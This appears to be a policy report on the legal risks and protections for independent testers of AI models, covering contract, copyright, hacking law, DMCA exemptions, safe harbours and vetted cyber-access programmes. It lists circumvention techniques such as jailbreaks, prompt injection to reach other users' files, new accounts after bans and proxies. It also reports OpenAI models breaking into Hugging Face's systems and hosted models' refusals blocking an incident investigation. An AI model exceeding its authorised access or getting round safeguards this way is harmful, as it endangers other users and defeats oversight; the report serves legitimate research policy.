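| Opening a new account after a ban | Usually a breach | Unlikely to matter | Risky | Not covered, in the Office's view |
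| Getting round a rate limit | Usually a breach | Unlikely to matter | Unclear, and worse if the service suffers | Not covered, in the Office's view |
| Using prompt injection to reach another user's files | Breach | Depends on the files | Probably a crime | Unclear |
| Removing safeguards from downloaded weights | Breach if the tester accepted a licence that forbids it | Possible infringement, if copyright protects weights | No issue on the tester's own machine | Probably not covered |
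| Breaking encryption on a model's files | Often a breach | Possible infringement | Depends on whose computer it is | Probably forbidden without an exemption |

### When terms bind a tester

Terms of service bind people who had fair notice of them and agreed. US courts generally enforce terms that a user accepted by clicking "I agree", but are less willing to enforce terms that a user could easily miss. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), people downloaded free software from a page that showed the licence only if they scrolled past the download button. The appeals court held that they had not agreed to the licence.

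A developer that makes people accept a licence before they download a model is therefore in a stronger position than one that only includes a licence file with the weights. Even then, a professional tester would find it hard to claim they didn't know about the file, because checking licences is part of the job.

Even a clear breach may not be worth a lawsuit. The usual remedy is money for the loss the breach caused, so a developer whose model failed a jailbreak test would have to show how much the test cost it. Courts seldom award contract damages for harm to reputation, which makes bad publicity a weak basis for a claim. A court order to stop testing is a more realistic threat, and so are legal fees where the terms make the user pay them, as Anthropic's consumer terms do.

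Some terms are void even if the user agreed to them. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids clauses in standard contracts that stop individuals from publishing reviews, including assessments of a product's performance. A provider would therefore have trouble using its consumer terms to suppress an individual's benchmark results. The provider could still object to any jailbreaks used to produce them, because the Act protects only the review.

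### Licences and people who never agreed to them

A contract binds only the people who made it. Whether a model licence applies to someone who got the weights from a friend therefore depends on whether copyright, which binds everyone, protects the weights. Henderson and Lemley doubt that it does.

The main reason to doubt that copyright protects model weights is that US law requires a human author, and an automated process sets the weights. A developer's staff shape the weights by choosing the data, the design and the training settings, and the developer can cite those choices as authorship, but nobody chose any particular number or could have predicted it. The cost of training doesn't strengthen the developer's claim. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court refused to protect the listings in a telephone directory because hard work is no substitute for creativity.

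Developers have a better case in Britain, where a 1988 statute gives copyright to some computer-generated works with no human author. The government has consulted on ending that protection.

A licence may still work as a contract where copyright does not apply. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a company sold telephone listings on disc under a licence that forbade commercial use of the consumer version. Matthew Zeidenberg bought that version and resold the listings online. The appeals court enforced the licence even though it assumed that copyright did not protect the listings. But it added that the licence would not affect someone who found the disc in the street. A person who downloads weights from a copy posted without the licence is in much the same position.

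In 2022, another appeals court was less willing to enforce contract terms. Genius, a website that publishes song lyrics it does not own, sued Google for copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. The court rejected the claim because federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to a right against copying. On that reasoning, a developer that sued people only for copying its weights could lose even if they had clicked "I agree". A claim that someone broke a ban on jailbreaking would be harder to dismiss because the ban restricts something other than copying.

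If copyright does protect weights, testers face larger penalties. A court can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement if the owner registered the work in time. But breaking a licence condition doesn't always infringe copyright. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), World of Warcraft players used a program that played for them, although the game's terms banned such programs. The appeals court held that the players had broken a contract but not infringed copyright, because the ban had nothing to do with copying or adapting the game.

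A jailbreak prompt that the licence forbids resembles that program, so a tester who sends one to a downloaded model probably breaches only the licence. Fine-tuning that the licence forbids is riskier because it produces an altered copy, and copyright owners control both copying and adaptation.

### Hacking law after Van Buren

The CFAA makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. It also covers deliberate damage, which could include flooding a service with requests until it fails. Companies can sue under the Act, usually if they lost at least $5,000 within a year. The cost of investigating an incident can count towards that sum.

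The leading case concerned Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia who took money to look up a number plate in a police database. He had a valid log-in, but department policy allowed searches only for police work. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had not violated the CFAA. A user exceeds authorised access by entering files, folders or databases that are off limits to them, not by using permitted ones for a bad reason.

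A jailbreak sent from a tester's own account looks much like Van Buren's search. The provider allows the tester to send prompts, but the tester sends one for a forbidden purpose. Prompt injection that makes an AI assistant hand over another customer's files is different because the tester was never allowed to see those files.

The Court left open whether written terms, and not just technical barriers, can put something off limits. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics wanted to test job sites for discrimination by creating fake profiles, which the sites' terms forbade. A federal trial court had already held in that case that merely breaking such terms would not violate the CFAA.

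Ignoring a personal ban is legally riskier than breaking general terms. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company kept collecting data from Facebook with users' permission after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked its internet addresses. An appeals court held that this was unauthorised access. Courts may read that decision more narrowly since *Van Buren*, but a tester who opens a new account after a ban is doing something similar to what the company did.

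Criminal charges against good-faith testers are unlikely for another reason. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer seek charges under the CFAA for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site. Under the department's definition, which Longpre and colleagues quote, researchers must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. They must also design the work to avoid harming individuals or the public, and use the results mainly to promote security or safety.

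The policy applies only to federal prosecutors. State prosecutors can still apply their own hacking laws, and a developer can still bring a civil claim. The policy also fits some AI research poorly. Making a chatbot reveal a password exposes a security flaw, but showing that it gives worse answers to women may not. In late 2024, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy reported that the department was exploring protections for people who disclose flaws in AI.

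### Britain and Belgium

British law is stricter on testers. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to access a program or data while knowing that the access is unauthorised, and it has no defence for good motives. The owner's consent makes the access lawful, so written permission matters even more than in the United States. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities.

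Belgium has had such a protection since February 2023. Researchers may look for vulnerabilities in a Belgian organisation's systems without its consent if they intend no harm, do no more than necessary, and promptly report what they find to the organisation and the national cybersecurity centre. They may not publish without the centre's agreement, so a public body controls disclosure rather than the company under test. But Belgian lawmakers were thinking of flaws in networks and software, and it is unclear whether a prompt that makes a model write a phishing email reveals a vulnerability in that sense.

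EU law also lets a lawful user of a computer program observe and test how it works, whatever the contract says. Testers could use this rule against a ban on reverse engineering if courts decided that a model is a program. Courts might decide otherwise, because weights are closer to data than to instructions.

### Section 1201 and digital locks

Congress passed section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) in 1998. With some exceptions, the section forbids people to bypass a technical lock that restricts access to a copyrighted work (U.S. Copyright Office, 2024). The usual examples are breaking the encryption on a film or on a car's software. Some courts hold that circumventing such a measure is unlawful even if the person never infringes copyright.

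Every three years, on the advice of the head of the Copyright Office, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions where the ban obstructs lawful uses. One exemption covers good-faith security research on devices the researcher acquired lawfully, or on computer systems whose owner or operator has authorised the work. A tester can therefore buy a household robot and break the encryption on its software to look for flaws, but can't do the same on a developer's servers without the developer's consent.

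The U.S. Copyright Office's *§ 201.40 Exemptions to prohibition against circumvention* lifts the ban on bypassing a lock, but not the separate ban on supplying tools for that purpose. A tester who lawfully broke a lock could therefore still get into trouble for publishing the program that did it.

#### What researchers asked for in 2024

The request for an AI exemption began with research on bias. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Section 1201 NPRM Includes Petitions for New Exemptions* (2023) describes a petition to let researchers bypass locks to study bias in generative AI and share their findings and techniques.

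In August 2024 the Hacking Policy Council, which lobbies on behalf of security research, and a group of academics including Longpre met the Copyright Office. The Council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024) records that they supported a wider exemption, for good-faith research into AI trustworthiness, "not limited to security or safety". The existing exemption covers only security research, but testers also look for discrimination, false statements and sexual images of real people, and a company could argue that none of this is security work.

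The Justice Department and members of Congress wrote to the Copyright Office to support legal protection for AI research. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the Office on exemptions from section 1201, said it would support one modelled on the exemption for security research. But section 1201 protects films and music as well as software. In April, the U.S. Copyright Office (2024) held a hearing with AI researchers and representatives of the bodies that license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs. These bodies have an interest in keeping any new exemption narrow.

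#### What the Copyright Office decided

The Librarian refused the exemption on 28 October 2024, following the Office's advice. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the main reason was that the researchers' difficulties came from "third-party control of online platforms", not from section 1201. An exemption from copyright law would not, for example, make OpenAI reopen a researcher's closed account.

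The reasoning behind the refusal was more useful to testers than the refusal itself was harmful. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Office concluded that several common techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201:

- using prompt injection or jailbreak prompts to get past a model's guardrails
- creating new accounts after a ban or suspension
- bypassing rate limits

The conclusion about jailbreaks is convincing. A refusal is one of the model's outputs, and a tester who gets around it already has permission to use the service. A rate limit similarly controls how often people use a service, not whether they may use it. The conclusion about new accounts is more debatable, because a ban is meant to keep someone out altogether.

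The Office's view is not an exemption, and a court could disagree with it. It also concerns only section 1201, so contract law and the CFAA still apply to all of these techniques. Harley Geiger, who co-wrote the Center's account, had represented the Hacking Policy Council before the Office and had reason to present the result as a success. But the account acknowledges gaps, including that breaking encryption to study an AI system for purposes other than security probably remains illegal.

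The list also leaves out some things that testers do. HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes for other organisations and had supported the request for an exemption, notes in *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* that banned researchers sometimes use proxy servers, which hide where a connection comes from. The Center does not mention proxies among the techniques that the Office considered, though the Office's reasoning may cover a proxy that merely helps someone open a new account.

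Companies have tried to use section 1201 against automated access. In December 2025 Google sued SerpApi, which collects Google's search results by machine and sells them. In July 2026 a judge dismissed the case but left Google free to file it again, according to Techdirt's *dmca 1201* page. SerpApi was copying search results, not testing a model, but a tester who queries a hosted service thousands of times might also have to get past measures against bots. The dismissal is mildly encouraging for such testers, but it does not settle whether section 1201 forbids getting past those measures.

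#### The rulemaking that began in 2026

The next round of exemptions opened in June 2026, and petitions were due on 24 August. On 28 October the U.S. Copyright Office said it planned to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). The exemption for security research should therefore continue until October 2030.

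It is unclear whether anyone asked again for an AI research exemption. In *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, Gayed (2026), who writes an investors' newsletter, reports that the Office received 25 petitions for new or expanded exemptions and grouped them into ten classes. Gayed identifies six of the classes, which cover captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, video games and repair. A petition for AI research could be in one of the other four. If there was no such petition, researchers will probably have to wait for the next round, whose exemptions would start in 2030.

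For the ten classes, supporters must submit their evidence by 7 December 2026 and opponents by 22 February 2027. Hearings follow in the spring.

In its one statement about AI, the Office confirmed that academics at non-profit institutions may break locks to compile training data for AI models under the exemptions for text and data mining, which it plans to renew. A university group can therefore break the encryption on a collection of e-books to train a model, within the exemptions' limits, but no exemption clearly applies if the group wants to break the encryption on someone else's model to test it for racial bias.

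### What a safe harbour would change

Developers can remove much of this risk without waiting for lawmakers. The CFAA and the British Act both depend on authorisation, so a company can take away the basis of the offence by authorising testing of its own systems. It can also promise not to sue testers, and it can suspend any terms that conflict with that promise.

Longpre and colleagues proposed two such commitments in 2024. The legal safe harbour would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits if they followed the company's vulnerability disclosure policy, the rules on how outsiders may test its systems and report flaws. The technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. Testers need both, because a company that promises not to sue could still suspend their accounts halfway through a study, and one that leaves their accounts open could still sue them.

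The proposal extends the Justice Department's definition of good faith beyond security to any unwanted behaviour that a company's usage policy normally forbids people to elicit. It would therefore cover a test of whether an image generator produces hateful pictures, which the department's policy might not cover.

Longpre and colleagues wanted to reduce companies' influence over who gets protection. One option was to let trusted universities or non-profits decide which researchers' accounts should be exempt from suspension. Another was to let companies keep suspending accounts but give researchers a transparent way to recover them. The second option protects researchers less, but it requires much less of companies because their automated systems can keep working as before.

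Part of their argument is that some research never happens. In informal discussions, they and their colleagues described people who started testing only after seeing others do it safely, and who chose mild attacks over more serious ones. Some shared results only with close contacts because they didn't know what they could safely publish. These are anecdotes, but one would expect people to behave this way when the terms forbid an activity and the company punishes it unpredictably.

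Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) pointed out in a later policy memo, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, that Congress already encourages bug bounties and protections for security research, but not for research on AI safety. One advantage of a public rule over a company's promise would be that the company couldn't withdraw the rule when the results become embarrassing.

### HackerOne's framework

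On 20 January 2026 HackerOne (2026) announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard set of promises that its customers can adopt. It extends the Gold Standard Safe Harbor of 2022, which covers research on conventional software.

An organisation that adopts HackerOne's safe harbour framework commits to treating good-faith AI research as authorised and taking no legal action against researchers who stay within the rules (SecurityBrief UK, *HackerOne launches safe harbour to protect AI testers*, 2026). It also grants limited exemptions from terms of service that would otherwise forbid the work, and supports researchers if a third party brings a claim over authorised research.

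Most of this matches the legal half of Longpre and colleagues' proposal. The listed commitments don't include a promise to keep testers' accounts open. An exemption from the terms would remove the usual reason for suspending a tester, but an automated system that detects jailbreaks could still suspend exempt accounts unless someone configures it to ignore them.

The framework applies only to AI systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. A bank could use it to authorise tests of its customer-service chatbot. If the chatbot runs on Claude, the bank could not waive Anthropic's rules on jailbreaking the model. If Anthropic objected, the bank would have to support the tester. That support might help in a dispute over legal liability, but it would not restore a closed account.

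A company cannot waive laws that protect other people, and its permission does not bind prosecutors. However, its written consent to tests of its own systems would usually make a hacking charge very hard to prove.

#### Who decides what counts as good faith

Many disputes would depend on whether the tester acted in good faith. In the guidance on its standard safe harbour, HackerOne excludes research whose purpose is extortion and tells researchers to ask before they do anything borderline. If the two sides disagree, HackerOne refers them to "common security research best practices" rather than to an arbitrator.

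That approach works reasonably well for conventional software, where researchers and companies have argued about good practice for decades, but less well for AI. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers had very different ideas about whether to warn a company before publishing, which kinds of red teaming were acceptable, and whether to release the prompts that worked. A tester who publishes a jailbreak after 30 days could therefore violate one group's best practice while following another's.

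Small changes to the definition can also favour the company. IBM's safe harbour policy (2025) requires researchers to avoid harm to "individuals, the public, and IBM", while the Justice Department's definition mentions only individuals and the public. IBM may have meant damaged systems and lost data, but a strict reader could also count sales lost after an unfavourable report. A developer that copies this wording should therefore say that publishing truthful findings does not count as harm.

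If a company offered a legal safe harbour, promising not to sue testers, and then sued one anyway, the tester could present the promise as a defence and a judge would decide whether the work met its conditions. But a user whose account is suspended can rarely get a court to reopen it in time to save a study. Independent review is therefore more valuable for suspensions than for lawsuits, though companies' promises so far mostly concern lawsuits.

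### What bug bounties allow

Many companies already give testers permission through bug bounties or through disclosure policies, which set similar rules but may offer no payment. HackerOne notes that the Justice Department recommends including a safe harbour statement in such policies. The protection covers only testing within the programme's scope, which developers have often limited to conventional security flaws.

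OpenAI's bounty, for example, excluded jailbreaks when it began in 2023. When Google launched a separate bounty for AI products in October 2025, it excluded jailbreaks that only produce bad content and asked users to report these through the product itself. It offered up to $30,000 for attacks such as making an AI assistant leak private data or take harmful actions on a user's account.

Companies have good reasons for this. A company can confirm that an attack leaked a user's emails and then fix the bug. If it paid for every rude or dangerous answer, it would receive thousands of reports about a weakness it already knew about and could not fully repair. But a company that doesn't want to pay for jailbreak reports could still promise not to punish the people who send them. When a programme uses the same scope for payment and protection, these testers get neither.

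Developers have run special programmes for the most serious jailbreaks. In May 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000, through HackerOne, for universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many dangerous questions instead of just one. Two months later OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got its ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. OpenAI chose participants through applications and invitations, and required them to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts and findings.

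Such secrecy is defensible when a successful prompt could help someone make a weapon. To get permission to test, however, participants give up the right to tell the public what they found. This kind of bounty helps a developer fix its model, but outsiders who want to know whether the safeguards work must rely on what the developer chooses to publish.

### Would attackers claim protection?

The main objection to safe harbours, that attackers would claim to be researchers, is weak against a promise not to sue. Criminals who want malware hide their identities, and the threat of a contract claim does little to deter them. The promise does not change what the model will answer, and an attacker who uses the answer to harm someone has broken the conditions and can still be sued or prosecuted.

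The objection that attackers could also benefit is stronger when the protection is against account suspension. Jailbreaking often takes many attempts, and closing an account after the first few dozen interrupts the attack. An attacker with a protected account could keep trying until something worked. A developer that grants this protection therefore needs a way to distinguish researchers from attackers, or at least to limit the harm done if it mistakes an attacker for a researcher.

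Prior registration is the simplest method. Testers give their names, describe their plans and list the accounts they will use, and the developer exempts only those accounts. This deters attackers who depend on anonymity and lets the developer watch the exempt accounts closely. Registration would not stop a patient attacker with a convincing employer, and a criminal who stole a registered account would gain its exemption.

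Registration can also exclude legitimate testers. Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to enter the company's access programmes, and that people without connections might hear nothing. If universities approve the accounts, the developer can no longer choose its critics, but independent researchers may still have nobody to vouch for them. Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney repeatedly suspended, had no obvious university to apply to. A non-profit that accepted applications from anyone would help, if someone paid staff to check them.

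Alternatively, the developer can judge testers afterwards, suspending suspicious accounts as usual and restoring them if the users can show that the work was research. Testers' conduct is more reliable evidence of this than their stated motives. A reviewer could check whether the tester had written down a plan beforehand, used only their own accounts and data, stopped once the flaw was clear, and reported it promptly. An attacker could fake some of this, but only by giving the developer a usable description of the attack, which would help it fix the weakness.

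Judging cases after the fact suits people who find a flaw by accident and so could not have registered beforehand. But an appeal that takes six weeks is little help to a student with a month to finish a project. The developer would therefore have to promise a deadline for deciding appeals, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic does in its terms.

Another problem is that the developer judges research that may embarrass it. Independent reviewers would address this, and could approve registrations, hear appeals or do both. They would need access to the relevant conversations, some of which may be confidential, and enough expertise to tell a careful experiment from a pretext. They would sometimes be wrong, as the experts in the *CyberDualEval* study were when they disagreed about which requests were risky. Unlike those experts, though, a reviewer considering an appeal knows who the tester is and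 what they did with the results.

A combination would probably work best. Registered testers could keep their accounts open while they study ordinary failures, such as bias or hateful output, where an attacker gains little from extra attempts. For dangerous subjects such as biological weapons, the developer could still suspend accounts first and promise a quick independent review. Some legitimate researchers would have to wait, but only for tests where a mistake could do the most damage.

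### Who has adopted what

Developers have been slow to accept either part of Longpre and colleagues' proposal. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer of general-purpose models offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators, and that companies' policies often discouraged outside evaluation. Even OpenAI's safe harbour for academic safety research is now hard to reconcile with its ban on unsolicited testing.

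HackerOne's framework gives companies ready-made wording, so they have one less excuse for not granting permission. HackerOne says its older safe harbour has been broadly adopted, but SecurityBrief UK's report on the AI version names no company that had adopted that version at launch. A developer that runs its bounty through HackerOne, as Anthropic has done, does not automatically adopt the new promises. Testers have to check whether the developer's own programme includes the framework and which products it covers.

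If a developer has made no general promise, a tester can ask for individual permission. An email from a sympathetic employee is better than nothing, but it may not bind the company or reach the team that suspends accounts. A useful letter would come from someone with authority to grant exceptions. It would list the accounts, models and techniques covered, specify what the tester may publish and when, and include a contact who can restore access if an automated system closes an account during the test.

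## Access programmes for vetted security professionals

OpenAI and Anthropic have standardised individual permission through programmes in which security professionals prove who they are and then get fewer refusals from the models. Members can use a model to look for flaws in software and networks, but membership doesn't give them permission to attack the model itself. Anthropic still applies its usage policy in full, so members need separate authorisation to jailbreak Claude. OpenAI also holds members to its usage policies, including the ban on unsolicited safety testing. A researcher who wants to study how a model's own safeguards fail therefore gains little by joining.

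### From application to revocation

Applicants start by showing who they are. Anthropic asks individuals for a physical photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and asks organisations for their legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI checks individuals' identities, requires them to be at least 18, and reviews organisations separately. Both companies also ask what work applicants do to help decide their tier, or level of access.

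Approval often has no effect until someone sets up the access. In a large organisation, an administrator has to choose which staff or projects get it. OpenAI's setting for relaxed refusals is also off until someone turns it on, so an approved researcher who overlooks it gets the same refusals as everyone else.

Developers can reduce refusals by relaxing the filters that screen requests or by training the model to refuse less. Removing the filters alone leaves the model's trained refusals in place. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports results from an internal test of advanced requests, such as getting past a log-in or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of the requests with its filters on and 2.0% with the filters relaxed for approved defenders. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less,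 completed 95.0%.

OpenAI chose these requests from the riskiest kinds of security work, so removing the filters may help much more with everyday defence. For offensive testing, though, people who had passed the checks for the lower tier were refused almost as often as people who had passed none.

In return, members accept monitoring. Anthropic normally requires them to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers. It may narrow or withdraw their access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI can remove an individual's access when their account no longer meets its security requirements, even if they have not misused the model.

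### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, alongside its model GPT-5.3-Codex. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), the company cited the difficulty of telling defensive requests from harmful ones. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, individuals could verify their identity online, and companies could request access for a whole team. Researchers who needed more permissive models could apply to an invitation-only programme. OpenAI aimed for very few users to need any of these routes.

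In April OpenAI began offering a more permissive model to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, told reporters that no one should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, as Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 companies that had signed up. Eight were banks or investment firms, and most of the others were large technology or security companies. OpenAI also gave credits for using its models to smaller security teams, including Trail of Bits and Semgrep.

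On 10 August OpenAI divided the programme, now part of a product suite called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware, responding to attacks and checking that a fix works. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for cybersecurity and is for advanced work such as developing exploits.

The difference between the tiers has grown as OpenAI has released stronger models. By late November, Blue members could get relaxed refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but they needed Red to get them on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Individuals can't apply for Red, although OpenAI says a few have it as an exception. Independent researchers can therefore normally use the newest model only with the same safeguards as the public. Organisations with Red need another approval to use GPT-6 Cyber.

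### Anthropic's Project Glasswing and Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic began with a much smaller group. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not plan to release generally because the model could find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. That flaw let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

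Project Glasswing gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, so early members could do a lot of testing for free.

In June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) described them as organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to choose who gets scarce access first, but it favours organisations with widely used software over skilled testers who have no such software.

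Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is open to a wider range of applicants. It originally offered one level of access to the company's Opus and Sonnet models. In October Anthropic added Mythos models and divided the programme into three tiers:

- Defense Access, for individuals and organisations, covers work such as incident response and confirming that a reported flaw is real.
- Red Team Access, for organisations only, covers authorised penetration testing and exploit development.
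- Specialized Access, also for organisations only, covers high-risk tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews applications with the US government, and existing Glasswing members move into this tier.

The evidence Anthropic requires for Red Team Access depends on the applicant. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or recent credit for a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A smaller firm with neither can instead show that it has been registered for at least a year, employs at least two certified testers and has done recent work. A company's internal team needs proof of an established security programme and evidence of its testers' skills.

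These requirements let small firms qualify, but they are awkward for people who work alone. A self-employed penetration tester has to apply through an organisation, because Red Team Access does not accept individuals. If the organisation has no accreditation or similar credential, the tester would also need a second certified tester.

Anthropic also offers some of the benefits of its strongest models without direct access to them. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the risk is greatest when users can write their own prompts, because an attacker can try to steer the model. Since August, Anthropic's Claude Security product has used Mythos 5 to scan a customer's code and list flaws with suggested repairs. A hospital could use such a service to secure its software, but a tester who has to try an attack themselves would still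 need direct access.

### Z.ai's temporary restrictions

In mid-August 2026, Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen safeguards, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported. During that time, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. Z.ai said it would reserve sensitive exploit features for vetted partners, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

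The company then released the weights under an MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Its programme gave the partners access about two weeks before the public, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic can keep deciding who uses their restricted models.

| Access | Who can get it | What it adds | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals for defensive work | Newest models usually keep standard safeguards |
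| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest models, and access to GPT-5.6-Cyber | GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |
| Anthropic, Defense | Individuals and organisations | Fewer blocks on defensive work, including with Mythos | Does not cover offensive testing |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations with evidence of their security work | Penetration testing and exploit development | Up to 75 users |
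| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations authorised to test critical systems | The highest-risk testing | Up to 25 users |
| Z.ai, early access to GLM-5.3 | Selected security partners | Use of the model before its public release | Gave only a two-week head start |

### What members still may not do

Members of OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes may test only systems that they own or have permission to test. OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy also forbids exceeding that permission, so a tester whose client has authorised an attack on one server can't use Daybreak to attack another.

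Anthropic prohibits some acts in every tier, including denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system until it stops working. Companies sometimes hire testers to find out whether their websites would withstand such an attack. Those testers would have to do that part of the job without Claude, even with the client's consent.

Members also face extra conditions when they do security work for clients rather than test their own systems. Anthropic requires separate approval for each security service that a member offers to clients, and offering one without approval is grounds for removal from the programme. If a member's staff use Claude to test a client's network, the client may receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed, not the model's raw output.

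OpenAI's rules are less clear for testing firms. Members may test systems they don't own if they have explicit authorisation, which seems to cover an ordinary penetration test for a client. But OpenAI also describes Daybreak as for internal use only and says members can't use it for their customers. This may mean only that customers can't use the model themselves. A firm should get written confirmation before relying on that reading, or ask about OpenAI's separate partner programme. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes how that programme brings its models into security firms' products and services.

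### Refusals and lost accounts

Many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Vetted professionals could still be refused. GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier model for approved users, completed only 57.3% of the requests in OpenAI's test of advanced security work, and researchers complained to the company about persistent refusals. Anthropic also warns approved members that its safeguards may block work their tier allows.

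In June and July, TechCrunch interviewed security researchers about friction with AI companies' restrictions. In August, it reported that five researchers had lost access, which OpenAI attributed to a technical error.

OpenAI describes what may be the same error in its troubleshooting guide. The company corrected a fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual Daybreak Blue accounts. It apologised and told users who received an email about the fault to verify their identity and apply again, but did not guarantee that they would regain access. OpenAI may have been right to repeat the checks if the fault had let people in without proper verification. Even so, researchers lost access because of OpenAI's mistake, possibly in the middle of a test.

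A failed identity check is hard to challenge. OpenAI's support staff can't override the decision or explain the checks behind it, though some users can try again. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days and recommends doing so if they have stronger evidence, but neither retrying nor reapplying is an independent review.

Security requirements can also exclude legitimate users. Individuals in Daybreak need a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. The key is a reasonable precaution because stolen accounts are a serious risk when the model will help with attacks. But the required security setting isn't available on employer-managed accounts, so some researchers will need a separate personal account or approval through their employer. OpenAI also doesn't offer Daybreak in every region.

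### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two of its models when they broke into systems belonging to the model-hosting site Hugging Face. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before it knew who was responsible, and its security team turned to AI to work out what the intruder had done.

The team first sent the attack logs to leading hosted models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the logs contained real attack commands, working exploits and traces of the channels used to control the attack. The providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. Hugging Face did not name the models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable.

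Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own computers, so the logs and the credentials they referred to never left the company. The investigation covered more than 17,000 actions by the attacker, according to SC Media. Approval for a vetted programme might have prevented the refusals, but it would not have kept this data inside the company.

Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it. It makes sense to apply early to vetted programmes for the same reason. Anthropic now includes incident response in Defense Access and aims to review applications within two days. That is quick for routine work but slow for a company trying to find out which of its passwords an intruder has stolen.

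The breach also matters to the debate over banning Chinese models in the United States. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, argues that a ban would have deprived Hugging Face, an American company, of a useful defence. Hugging Face could still have used open-weight models from other countries. But GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June, according to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026). Any substitute would probably have been weaker, though it might have been good enough to read logs.

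The incident shows that safeguards can obstruct an investigation when delay does the most harm, even if the defender has plenty of AI expertise. A smaller company might not have had the staff or computers to run a large model itself. One incident can't show how often safeguards obstruct investigations.

Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) notes that the company's choice of model attracted even more attention than the attack. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* treats model refusals as a wider problem for security teams that depend on hosted models, and recommends that they track how often a model refuses. This would give a team evidence for changing providers or keeping an open-weight model ready.

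### How far open models trail in cybersecurity

CAISI judged the cyber capabilities of GLM-5.2, released in June, to be similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. That put GLM-5.2 about four months behind on this measure. In October, Epoch AI estimated the gap between open-weight and closed models at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The two estimates cover different models and use different methods, so they don't show that the gap grew between June and October.

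Attackers were further behind the strongest restricted model. Anthropic reported in April that Mythos Preview was substantially better than Opus 4.6 on a cybersecurity benchmark, so members of Project Glasswing were already using a stronger model than the best one anyone could download in June. This is good evidence that restricted access gave them a head start.

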